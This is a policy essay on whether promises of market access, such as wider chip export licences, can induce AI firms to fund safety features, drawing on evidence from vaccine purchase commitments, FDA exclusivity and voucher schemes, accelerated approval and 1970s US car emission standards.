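# Conditional market access as an incentive for safety investment by AI firms

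## How a promise of market access can pay for safety

Conditional market access is permission to sell, or to sell more, that depends on meeting a stated safety or security condition. Most of it is routine. Carmakers must meet emissions limits before they can sell new models, and drug companies must finish trials before they can sell a medicine. Some policy researchers want to use conditional access to get AI companies to invent safety features as well as install them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed "advance export market commitments", which promise wider export markets to chip companies that build certain security features into their AI chips. The company would fund the research in return for permission to export more widely. Whether the promise leads companies to build these features depends partly on why they hadn't built them already.

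### Why companies spend too little on safety

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the textbook model. Let x be what a company spends on care, a(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. The best x for society minimizes x + a(x)h. A company that must pay for all the harm minimizes the same sum, so it chooses the same x. If it pays for only a fraction f and strangers bear the rest, it minimizes x + f·a(x)h and spends less on care. With f at one tenth, it stops at the point where one more dollar of care would save the company one dollar and reduce the total expected harm by ten dollars.

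For AI companies, f is probably well below one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a real person without consent, the victim is harmed but the developer loses no money. Competition makes this worse, since a company that holds a model back for more testing can lose customers to one that doesn't.

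Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models that race with three AI labs passing through a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all three, so each considers only part of the danger its own speed adds, while going faster also improves its odds of winning the market. Gan assumes that racing labs get through in 18 months, a figure taken from a published scenario, and in the model they would take 69 months under a common rule. Because the 18 months is assumed, the more interesting result is how much each of the two causes contributes to the extra catastrophe risk from racing. Averaged over the order in which the model removes the causes, the contest for the market explains 65 percent of that extra risk if full-speed development carries a 75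 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. The shared danger explains the rest. If this is roughly right, charging companies for the harm they do fixes only part of the problem, and what they can sell and when also matters.

Firms also capture only part of the benefit of their safety work. Kalil (2006), in the Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The estimate covers innovation in general, but there is little reason to expect firms to capture more of the value of safety research. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), such research is mostly intangible, like algorithms, and spillovers are most common with intangibles. Its costs are also fixed and upfront. Tsoy (2026),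 in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a company that provides a model to competing businesses may underinvest in the model's safety because the fees it can negotiate don't cover all the value it creates. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI labs put "tens to hundreds of times more" into making their systems powerful than into making them safe. The ratio alone doesn't prove that labs invest too little in safety, but together with the leaks, it makes that likely.

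### Grants, tax credits, mandates and lawsuits

Governments can change the company's financial incentives in several ways. Push funding is public money paid for research or development before anyone knows the result, usually as a grant. A pull incentive is a reward that a company receives only after it delivers what the government required.

Grants suit exploratory work that no company could expect to own. Private donors make them too. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, for example, seeks research on chips that can verify and enforce rules about their own use. But the funder has to choose whom to back while knowing less than the applicants do, and loses the money if the work fails. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, recommend supplementing push funding, such as grants, with pull funding because pull funding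 doesn't require the funder to pick winners in advance.

Pull incentives have the opposite weakness, because the company must find the money first. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), summarizing the legal scholars Daniel Hemel and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, writes that patents and prizes give a strong incentive to succeed, but inventors may respond more to grants and tax credits, which come earlier and are more certain, because capital is hard to raise and people dislike risk. A large chip company can fund years of research on the promise of an export license, but a start-up needs money to pay its engineers before any license arrives.

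A tax credit leaves the choice of project to the company. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would offer a credit of 25 percent of qualifying research spending above the previous year's level. To receive it, companies would have to publish their findings and keep a public policy on how they will handle risk as their models improve. The credit would expire after ten years. Companies would receive it even if the research failed, but they would still pay 75 percent of the cost. A credit of that size therefore makes a project worthwhile only if the company already values it at three quarters of its cost or more. Very few projects that mainly protect strangers may meet that threshold.

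A mandate requires safety instead of persuading companies to invest in it. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and can drive the model provider out of the market. A mandate is also a form of conditional market access, but the company stands to lose a market it already has rather than gain a new one. Gaining a market makes the company richer, and such rewards can affect the speed of development. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modeled a technology race and found several scenarios in which rewarding companies for following safety measures sped up development while keeping their choices safe. In Gan's model, however, faster development is usually dangerous in itself.

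Liability makes the company pay for harm after it happens, which pushes f back toward one. Shavell shows that if a company faces liability for only one harm in four, courts can restore the incentive by setting damages at four times the harm. This fails when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Liability is also expensive. Shavell reports estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

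Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and rules made in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what the system costs to run. For AI, the first favors liability, because developers know far more about their systems than any agency does. The second and third favor rules, because the worst harms could bankrupt any company and victims would struggle to trace many of the others to a particular design choice. A promise of market access shares the main difficulty of such rules, which is that an agency has to write down what it wants and test for it.

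### A purchase, a head start or relief

The pull incentives that governments offer companies come in three forms, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

With a guaranteed purchase, the government or a donor supplies the demand and has to find the money for it. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price. Kremer and colleagues helped design the best-known one, for which donors pledged $1.5 billion toward vaccines for countries too poor to attract manufacturers on their own.

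The government needs no such fund to give a company an advantage over its rivals. It can bar competitors for some years (exclusivity) or decide on the company's product earlier (speed). Ouellette (2015) recalls in *Patentable Subject Matter and Nonpatent Innovation Incentives* that she and Hemel grouped exclusivity with patents, as a reward that comes after success, is sized by the market, and is paid by users of the product. The advantage shrinks as more companies earn it, and priority in review is worth nothing once every company has it.

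Relief from a restriction means only that the government stops blocking a sale. CNAS's "advance export market commitments" are relief, although the name comes from the vaccine scheme. Nobody promises to buy the chips, so the company still has to find customers, who may not want the safety feature. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, wanted prizes to depend on a market test, because past prizes had mostly rewarded demonstrations rather than products that people could use at scale. A vaccine that countries order has passed a test of what the donors care about. An order for an AI chip shows that the chip is fast, but not that its location verification (the check that it is still in the country or region to which the seller lawfully sold it) works. Some buyers would even pay more for a chip without it.

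Relief also has value only if the restriction would otherwise stand. If a company expects the government to drop the restriction next year regardless, it gains very little by building the feature, because it would soon have access either way. It also gains little if it can avoid the restriction by slightly altering its product, or if the restriction covers a market where it had few customers anyway. So the government needs a restriction that it would really keep in place for companies that build nothing, and would really lift for those that build. This is difficult because lifting a restriction that does a lot of good means losing those benefits, while companies will suspect that a restriction that does no good will soon be dropped.

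### When the promise is worth taking

A company that weighs gains and losses evenly, and gets no other benefit from the feature, should invest when

p × s × V > c

Here V is the present value of the extra profit from access, compared with what the company would earn if it built nothing. s is the chance that the feature passes the government's test, p is the chance that the government keeps its promise, and c is the cost of the work.

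Take an invented case in which V is $1 billion, s is 0.8 and c is $200 million. The company can expect p × $800 million, so it invests only if p exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.5 it comes out $200 million ahead on average, and at p = 0.2 it loses $40 million. The threshold moves a good deal when the other terms change:

| Case | V | s | c | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | 0.8 | $200 million | 0.25 |
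| A 25 percent tax credit on the whole cost | $1 billion | 0.8 | $150 million | 0.19 |
| Profit arrives after four years, discounted at 10 percent a year | $683 million | 0.8 | $200 million | 0.37 |
| A harder test | $1 billion | 0.4 | $200 million | 0.50 |
| An even chance that the restriction goes anyway | $500 million | 0.8 | $200 million | 0.50 |

If the chance that the restriction is lifted anyway rises to three in four, V falls to $250 million, and a company breaks even only if it fully trusts the promise. It may not, since a government can be tempted to break its word once the company has spent the money (time inconsistency) or to demand more for the same permission (hold-up).

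The condition has no term for how much harm the feature prevents. The company has the same incentive to build a useless feature as an excellent one if they cost the same and pass the same test. An easier test raises s, which makes the investment more attractive but provides less safety. Protection therefore depends entirely on how the agency writes its requirement for market access and checks that companies meet it.

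### Who pays

CNAS argued that export promises could bring about the research "without spending public money", because restrictions already cost chip companies so much revenue that permission to sell is worth a lot to them. This is fair in the sense that the government would not have to give those companies research grants. It is also nearly right about the budget as a whole. CNAS did recommend public funding for some outside research, along with programs to attack the features and find their flaws, but these would probably cost little compared with the engineering.

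Costs can fall outside the budget, however. In *Taxation by Regulation*, Posner (1971) observed that regulated companies often use profits from some services to fund others that lose money, sometimes indefinitely. He explained this practice as a tax imposed through regulation. A company that spends $200 million on a security feature and recovers it from sales in the newly opened market is in much the same position, and its buyers pay the tax through higher prices. If competitors without the feature hold prices down, its shareholders pay instead.

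Buyers may be the right people to charge. Hemel and Ouellette (2013), in *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, observe that all taxpayers generally pay for grants, tax credits and prizes, while mainly the product's buyers pay for patents, which is hard to defend for life-saving drugs and easier for luxury goods. Advanced AI chips are closer to luxury goods than to life-saving drugs, and a government may be content for foreign data centers to pay.

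Conditional market access can also hurt rivals. Even if the government doesn't grant exclusive access, which shuts rivals out deliberately, the fixed cost of meeting the safety conditions can exclude smaller companies. A company that expects only $100 million in extra profit from the new market won't spend $200 million on safety to enter it, even if it fully trusts the government's promise, so the market goes to its larger competitors.

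When the reward is relief from an export restriction, the greatest harm may be to national security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restriction prevents $3 billion of expected harm, and that a feature that replaces it prevents 90 percent of that. The public bears the remaining $300 million of harm, which is more than the $200 million the government saved by not funding the research itself. As an example of such harm, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, argue that outright sales of AI chips to China reduce America's lead in AI for little benefit.

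The public could also end up better off if a feature on the chip did nearly as good a job as the export restriction it replaced. CNAS argues for on-chip features partly because broad export controls hurt American companies and risk alienating partner countries. Relaxing those controls would undo some of this damage. But CNAS also warns that the existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against an adversary trying to defeat it.

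## Drugs and vaccines: guaranteed purchases, longer exclusivity and faster review

Much of the evidence on whether pull incentives work comes from medicine, where governments and donors have offered them to drug companies since the 1990s. Donors guaranteed to buy a vaccine for poor countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, has offered longer exclusivity, faster review, and permission to sell a drug before the evidence for it is complete. Companies responded to all of these offers, but they sometimes did much less than the designers had hoped, usually because they could earn the reward by doing something easier than meeting the real goal.

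### The pneumococcal vaccine

In the mid-2000s, pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Those countries could not pay much for a vaccine. Once a company had built a factory to supply them, aid agencies could also push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, a risk known as hold-up.

The advance market commitment set the price before companies built anything. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, opened the scheme in 2009. Under the terms Kremer and colleagues describe, companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company also received a share of the fund, in proportion to how much of a projected need of 200 million doses a year it committed to supply.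 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year in 2010, which secured each of them 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million, to be paid as a top-up on its early sales. The countries using the vaccine paid about 20 cents a dose, and donors paid nearly all the rest.

By 2016 companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 it had reached nearly half the children in the eligible countries, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest of these countries, started only in 2017 and in just five states. The price fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. At the initial price, the vaccine cost about $83 for each year of healthy life saved.

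The commitment may deserve only part of the credit for the vaccine's benefits, however. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. This history supports critics who have called the scheme a giveaway to companies, because donors don't need to pay for research that companies have already done. Kremer and colleagues accept that they have no valid counterfactual. Nobody knows when the vaccines would have reached poor countries without the commitment, or at what price.

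The best substitute they offer is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster, and its shortages were milder. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But this compares only two vaccines, which may have differed in more than their funding. *Unjournal Evals*, a post about an outside evaluation of the work, points to "obvious next steps" for checking the estimates' robustness. The comparison makes it fairly likely that the commitment got factories built sooner, but it provides no evidence that the commitment led to the invention of a vaccine.

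Activists also complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have joined for less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90 and one probably had much higher costs than the other. But they argue that offering too little is the worse mistake, because children go without the vaccine if companies refuse. The strength of this argument depends on what else the money could buy. If donors could save a year of healthy life for $500 elsewhere, they should have preferred $3.50 to $2 unless they were about 95 percent sure that companies would accept $2. If they could save one for $150, being 75 percent sure would have been enough to justify the lower offer. So a generous reward makes sense for a product whose benefits are large and well established, but is harder to defend for a security feature that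 may not work.

### Products near to and far from completion

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) worked out the theory in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* and found that the best design depends heavily on how much of a vaccine's development remains.

When a product is nearly finished, the company has already paid for most of the research, and the donor mainly needs it to build a large enough factory. The original plan for the pneumococcal scheme would have paid a fixed top-up on each dose until the fund ran out. In the model, this gives a monopolist no reason to build a larger factory, because it will eventually collect the whole fund with a small one. A larger factory only brings the money in sooner, which is worth nothing extra if the unspent fund earns interest. Tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it commits to, as the final scheme did, works better,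 and a contract that specifies the size of the factory works better still.

For a distant product, the reward has to make the research worth starting. Let R be the cost of the research, π the profit the company could earn by bargaining with buyers if there were no commitment, F the size of the fund, and β the fraction of the gains that the company wins when it bargains. The company invests if

R ≤ π + βF

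and the smallest fund that works is therefore (R − π)/β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research costs $500 million, the company could expect to earn $200 million without a commitment, and β is one half. The shortfall is $300 million, but the fund has to be $600 million, because the donor bargains half of its value back through a lower price.

This assumes that the fund pays only for a useful product, but the further away a product is, the harder it is to define "useful" in a contract. Suppose a worthless vaccine can meet the contract's specification as well as a good one. To win companies' trust, the donor has committed the fund irrevocably, so it can't recover the money by rejecting a bad vaccine. The donor does better to accept the vaccine and bargain with the company for part of the fund. The company can then expect βF whether or not it does the research, so the fund no longer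 affects its decision, and it invests only if R ≤ π. In the example, the company would skip the research and collect $300 million for a worthless product.

In the model, the solution is to make the country that receives the vaccine pay a small part of the price. The country has no claim on the locked fund, so it won't pay even a few cents for a vaccine that does nothing. Kremer and colleagues call this copayment a "kill switch", and with it the company again has to do the research to get the money. The copayment works because the country that pays it also suffers if the vaccine is useless. Promises of chip exports have no equivalent, because the buyers don't need a working security feature.

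Distant products do have one advantage for donors. A company that is about to start production knows its costs better than the donor does and can use this to get a higher price, whereas years earlier neither of them knows what the costs will be. In some versions of the model, this makes a distant product cheaper for the donor overall, even though the donor has to help pay for the research.

Politics favors products that are nearly finished, because their makers lobby harder than companies with only an early idea, and politicians want a success while they are still in office. The pneumococcal donors may have chosen their target partly because they wanted a quick success. They also reserved some of the money for later suppliers, which may have helped attract a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. Its vaccine qualified in 2019 at a reported $2 a dose, but it also had substantial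 push funding. Reserving money for later suppliers would be riskier for a product that is far from finished, because it reduces the reward for whoever succeeds first.

The purchase of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine is closer to a purchase commitment for unfinished research. The US government promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorized it for emergency use, and Pfizer still had to invest considerably more after signing. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, study the US Covid-19 program alongside the pneumococcal scheme. They see strong promise in such commitments but argue that governments need to complement them. Pfizer could also expect enormous sales worldwide, so its success is weak evidence of what a promised purchase can do on its own.

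### Six extra months for testing a drug in children

Doctors have long given children drugs tested only in adults. Historically, only about 20 percent of the drugs prescribed for children had been tested in children and approved for that use, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, a study of questionnaires for young patients. In 1997 Congress began offering six more months of protection from generic competitors to companies that carry out the pediatric studies the FDA requests.

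Companies took up the offer, conducting more than 300 studies between 1998 and May 2008, which led to 148 changes in drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. About half of the studies tested whether a drug worked in children, a third examined how children's bodies process it, and a fifth examined safety. The evidence of cause and effect is stronger here than for the vaccine scheme, because the industry had done rather little pediatric research before the late 1990s and had no other obvious reason to start. From 2003, however, a law that let the FDA require such studies may have prompted some of them.

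The extra six months cover the drug's sales to adults as well as children, so the reward depends on how well the drug sells and hardly at all on what the pediatric studies cost or how much doctors learn from them. In 2007, Li and colleagues estimated very large returns for blockbusters and possible losses for some other drugs, according to *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*. They concluded that the program overpays the makers of blockbusters.

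*The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* summarizes a later study of 141 trials by Sinha and colleagues (2018). The median cost of investment was $36.4 million, and the median net return, among the 48 drugs with financial data, was $176 million. The net return was 680 percent of the cost for the median drug, less than 80 percent for a quarter of the drugs, and more than 1,270 percent for another quarter. The trials led to 29 extended uses, three new uses, and new safety information for 16 drugs. Most of these companies would presumably have run the trials for a much smaller reward, but Congress had offered every drug the same six months of extra exclusivity.

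*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* shows how little the reward can have to do with the work. It covers four drugs for which companies earned the extra protection between 2018 and 2023:

| Drug | Pediatric trials | Estimated revenue from exclusivity | Approved for children afterwards | Years from first approval to exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 2 | $65 million | No | 13 |
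| Dasatinib | 5 | $389 million | Yes | 12 |
| Eribulin | 3 | $42 million | No | 12 |
| Ruxolitinib | 2 | $741 million | No | 11 |

The trials cost the manufacturers $156 million in total and brought in about $1.24 billion in revenue. Two trials of ruxolitinib earned more than eleven times as much as two trials of sunitinib.

Only one of the four drugs won approval for children, but the trials were still useful, because doctors also need to know when a drug doesn't help children. The FDA is right to grant the exclusivity whatever the results. If it rewarded only good results, companies would avoid the trials most likely to produce bad ones. A government that rewards AI companies for testing their models would have the same reason to reward unwelcome findings.

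More worryingly, companies earned the exclusivity 11 to 13 years after the FDA first approved each drug (last column of the table). The extra months come at the end of a drug's protection, so a company loses little by studying the drug in children late. In the meantime, doctors have to treat children without the results.

Patients and insurers pay for the scheme through another half year of brand-name prices, and generic manufacturers lose half a year of sales. Sinha and colleagues suggested that policymakers consider funding the trials directly, which Congress had already done for some drugs. A 2002 law had the National Institutes of Health sponsor studies of off-patent drugs, for which six more months of protection is worth nothing. Besides costing less, direct funding lets a public funder choose a drug because many children need it, even if nobody makes much money from it. But it has the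 usual drawbacks of push funding.

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 took a third approach, letting the FDA require pediatric studies if a considerable number of children are likely to use a drug, or if the drug would offer them an important advantage over existing treatments. The company must do the studies even if the drug sells too little for six months of exclusivity to cover their cost. The requirement covers drugs that the voluntary scheme misses, but it can be hard on small companies. When the European Union introduced its own pediatric rules, *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations* warned that unexpectedly difficult trials could put research at risk, especially in small and medium-sized firms.

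### Priority review vouchers

The economists David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeffrey Moe proposed another reward, the priority review voucher, in 2006, and Congress adopted it the next year. *The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher* explains that a company receives a voucher when it wins approval for a qualifying tropical disease drug. The company can sell the voucher or use it to get a priority review for any other drug. The FDA aims to finish a priority review of a new drug in six months, compared with ten for a standard review. Congress extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases in 2012, and later to medical countermeasures, such as drugs against biological attacks.

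Being able to sell the voucher matters most to small companies. A start-up with one drug has no second drug to use the voucher on, but it can sell the voucher to a large company that expects to earn a great deal from four more months on the market. Ridley (2017), in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, counted four sales by 2016, at an average of $200 million. Prices have varied considerably since. PaxVax got $290 million for the voucher it earned with a cholera vaccine, while the vouchers for a tuberculosis drug and a chikungunya vaccine sold for $105 million and $103 million. In December 2025 vouchers were selling for about $150 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *House passes bill that reauthorises the FDA's paediatric priority voucher pathway*. Egetis Therapeutics has since agreed to sell, for $190 million, a voucher that the FDA granted in September 2026, and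 Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $195 million, as RTTNews reported in *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*.

A growing supply of vouchers may explain the fall in their price to around $100 million. The price later rose after the rare-disease program had lapsed for more than a year, when buyers could reasonably expect fewer vouchers. A company starting to develop a drug can't know what its voucher will be worth when it finishes.

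Whether the prospect of a voucher leads to new research is harder to establish, and the evidence for tropical diseases is discouraging. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, examined all 14 products that earned tropical disease vouchers between 2007 and 2024. About half had been in use in a country with the disease before the FDA approved them, some of them for decades:

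| Drug | Disease | In use by | FDA approval | What happened to the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benznidazole | Chagas disease | 1971 | 2017 | Novo Nordisk bought it at an unknown price |
| Nifurtimox | Chagas disease | 1970s | 2020 | Not known |
| Triclabendazole | Liver fluke | 1986 | 2019 | Novartis used it |
| Miltefosine | Leishmaniasis | 2002 | 2014 | Gilead bought it for $125 million |
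| Artemether-lumefantrine | Malaria | 2002 | 2009 | Novartis used it |

The drugs qualified because the FDA hadn't approved them before, even though patients had already used them. The clearest example is miltefosine, which a World Health Organization program helped develop from 1995 as a treatment for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. A Canadian company, Paladin Labs, bought the drug in 2008 for $8.5 million. The next owner, Knight Therapeutics, gathered data from existing studies, submitted them to the FDA, and sold the resulting voucher for $125 million.

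Patients gained little from that sale. Shortages of miltefosine continued in Asia, and its registration reportedly lapsed in countries across Africa and Latin America. A course of treatment costs about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan. The law required FDA approval but didn't require the company to make the drug available where people have the disease. Benznidazole's approval helped patients slightly more. The number of people obtaining it in the United States rose from fewer than five a month to 13 a month, but about 300,000 people there have the infection.

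Some of the other products are better evidence for vouchers. Johnson & Johnson's Janssen and the nonprofit TB Alliance developed bedaquiline, a new drug for tuberculosis that resists standard treatment. Patients in more than 150 countries have received about 800,000 courses. But the Gates Foundation and the US aid agency also helped to fund the drug, so the voucher may have made little difference. Moxidectin had been a veterinary drug since the 1990s, and its developer had to work out new formulations and doses before people could take it for river blindness. A company might well skip this kind of useful research without a reward.

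Goh and colleagues find little evidence that vouchers led to new treatments for tropical diseases, and recommend that Congress repeal the program. If Congress keeps it, they suggest excluding drugs with a long history of use abroad, and requiring companies to register their drugs in affected countries or sell them at affordable prices. Their study includes only products that won approval, so it leaves out projects that companies started in the hope of a voucher and later abandoned or haven't finished. With only 14 awards in 17 years, a modest effect on research would also be hard to detect. The study does show that the program often rewarded companies for completing paperwork on old drugs.

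The case for the vouchers for rare childhood diseases is stronger. The FDA has awarded 63 of these vouchers for drugs that treat 47 diseases, and NORD (2025), a patient organization that campaigned to keep the program, reports that 43 of those diseases had no treatment before. These drugs are much less likely to be old ones that a company merely registered. Still, the count doesn't show how many of them would have been developed without a voucher. Companies might have developed some of them anyway, since drugs for rare diseases can sell for very high prices.

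Congress let this program expire in December 2024. On February 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that revived it through September 2029, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). The lapse and renewal could serve as a rough test of whether investors value the vouchers. *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in rare-disease biotech companies has increased since the renewal, but biotech investment may have been recovering for other reasons. The new law requires the Government Accountability Office to study the program's effectiveness, according to the law firm Akin's *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program* (2026). Drugs usually take longer than three and a half years to develop, so the extension mainly helps companies that already have a drug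 in trials.

Vouchers cost taxpayers little because the buyer pays the company that earned the voucher. The buyer recovers the money by selling its own drug sooner, and patients who need that drug benefit from getting it earlier. But vouchers put a less visible burden on the FDA, whose staff have to hurry the review of a drug that wouldn't have qualified for priority on its merits, and other work may have to wait.

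### Vouchers at the commissioner's discretion

In June 2025, then FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a different voucher that promised a review in one or two months. Companies could not sell these national priority vouchers or move them to another drug. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five aims, including affordability and bringing manufacturing back to the United States. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*.

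The program sped up approvals, but it can hardly have led companies to invent the drugs approved so far. One was a higher dose of Wegovy, Novo Nordisk's existing weight-loss drug, which the FDA approved in March 2026, nine months after announcing the program. A drug ready for review that quickly was already well advanced when the program was announced. At most, the vouchers could have influenced things a company can change in a few months, like its prices or where it plans to build a factory.

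pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) describes complaints that officials chose recipients through an opaque process and may have rewarded companies for agreeing to President Trump's demands on drug prices or for investing in American manufacturing. Critics also said that the voucher program had no basis in statute. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month review timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Officially, the drugs had to meet the same standards as any others.

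Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program and was still accepting applications without acting on them. The Department of Health and Human Services disputes this and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA considers feedback from a public hearing in June. Either way, a company can't predict whether it will get a voucher, or even whether anyone will read its application, so it would be unwise to spend much on trying to earn one.

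### Accelerated approval

Companies receive all of these rewards after they have done what the government asked, or at least after they have made a binding commitment. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992, the reward comes first. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but it has to run further trials to confirm that benefit. For example, a cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

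Accelerated approval gets promising drugs to dying patients years earlier, but it weakens the company's incentive to finish the confirmatory trial. Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year and has a one-in-three chance of failing that trial, after which the FDA would take it off the market. Each year of delay is then worth $100 million to the company on average. A good result might raise sales, but a company whose drug already sells well has less to gain from one. Trials can also run late through no fault of the company, because patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo in a trial when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

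Makena, an injection for preventing premature birth, shows how long the process can take. The FDA approved it in 2011, and a larger confirmatory trial showed no benefit in 2019. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company fought the proposal and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. Patients and insurers paid for twelve years for a drug that the larger trial suggests did nothing. An agency that licensed AI chips for export on a promise to finish a security feature later would have an even harder time, because it could stop future sales but probably couldn't recover the chips already exported.

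Congress changed the terms in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report their progress about every six months. The law also gives the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. Requiring the trial to start early is probably the most useful of these changes, because the company then has to commit money and recruit patients while it still needs something from the FDA. But the law lets the FDA decide when to require this, and patients who have no other treatment will often press officials not to wait.

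## Car emissions: standards that companies could not yet meet

In 1970, the US Congress set limits on car pollution that nobody yet knew how to meet. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers could not sell a model that failed, whereas accelerated approval lets drug companies sell a drug before they finish studying it. The limits were a technology-forcing standard, which is a legal requirement that no technology on the market can meet when the government sets it.

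Congress had lost patience with gentler rules. Earlier laws had tied emission limits to what existing technology could do, and the technology had improved slowly, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling on the new limits. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls.

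### Delays and the catalytic converter

The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith and the technology still wasn't available. One senator called this a "realistic escape hatch". Five companies applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, turned them all down.

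The evidence was thin on both sides. Only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. Ruckelshaus had to project how the cars would perform, adjusting for lead in the fuel, wear, and the differences between prototypes and production cars. One EPA official argued that wrongly refusing a delay was safer than wrongly granting one, because the agency could later relax limits that proved impossible but could hardly tighten them again once companies had relied on a delay.

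The D.C. Circuit saw a serious problem with this argument. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors because it had worked on the most promising kind of catalyst. If General Motors failed to meet the limits in 1974, the EPA would probably relax them to a level the company could reach. Ford would then have spent money on cleaner cars that drove worse, and would have to sell them against cars without those drawbacks. The court sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973.

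At the new hearings, every carmaker said that catalysts couldn't yet achieve the required cuts, and that fitting them to all cars at once would probably stop production lines. Chrysler added that many would fail in customers' hands, but Ford and General Motors thought they could start with a limited number of cars. The consumer advocate Nader pointed out in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…* that two Japanese companies, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda), had already met the 1975 limits in EPA tests. But they used unusual engines, and nobody at the hearings seriously claimed that the industry could replace its conventional engines in time to meet demand.

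Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 and set interim limits, which were stricter in California. The state bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so companies could learn to mass-produce catalysts there without risking their whole output. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) gives the limits, in grams per mile:

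| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim federal limit | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim California limit | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Even the interim limits were too strict for the industry. Time magazine reported that General Motors' chairman was "dismayed", and Henry Ford II promised to look for legal and political ways to soften the limits.

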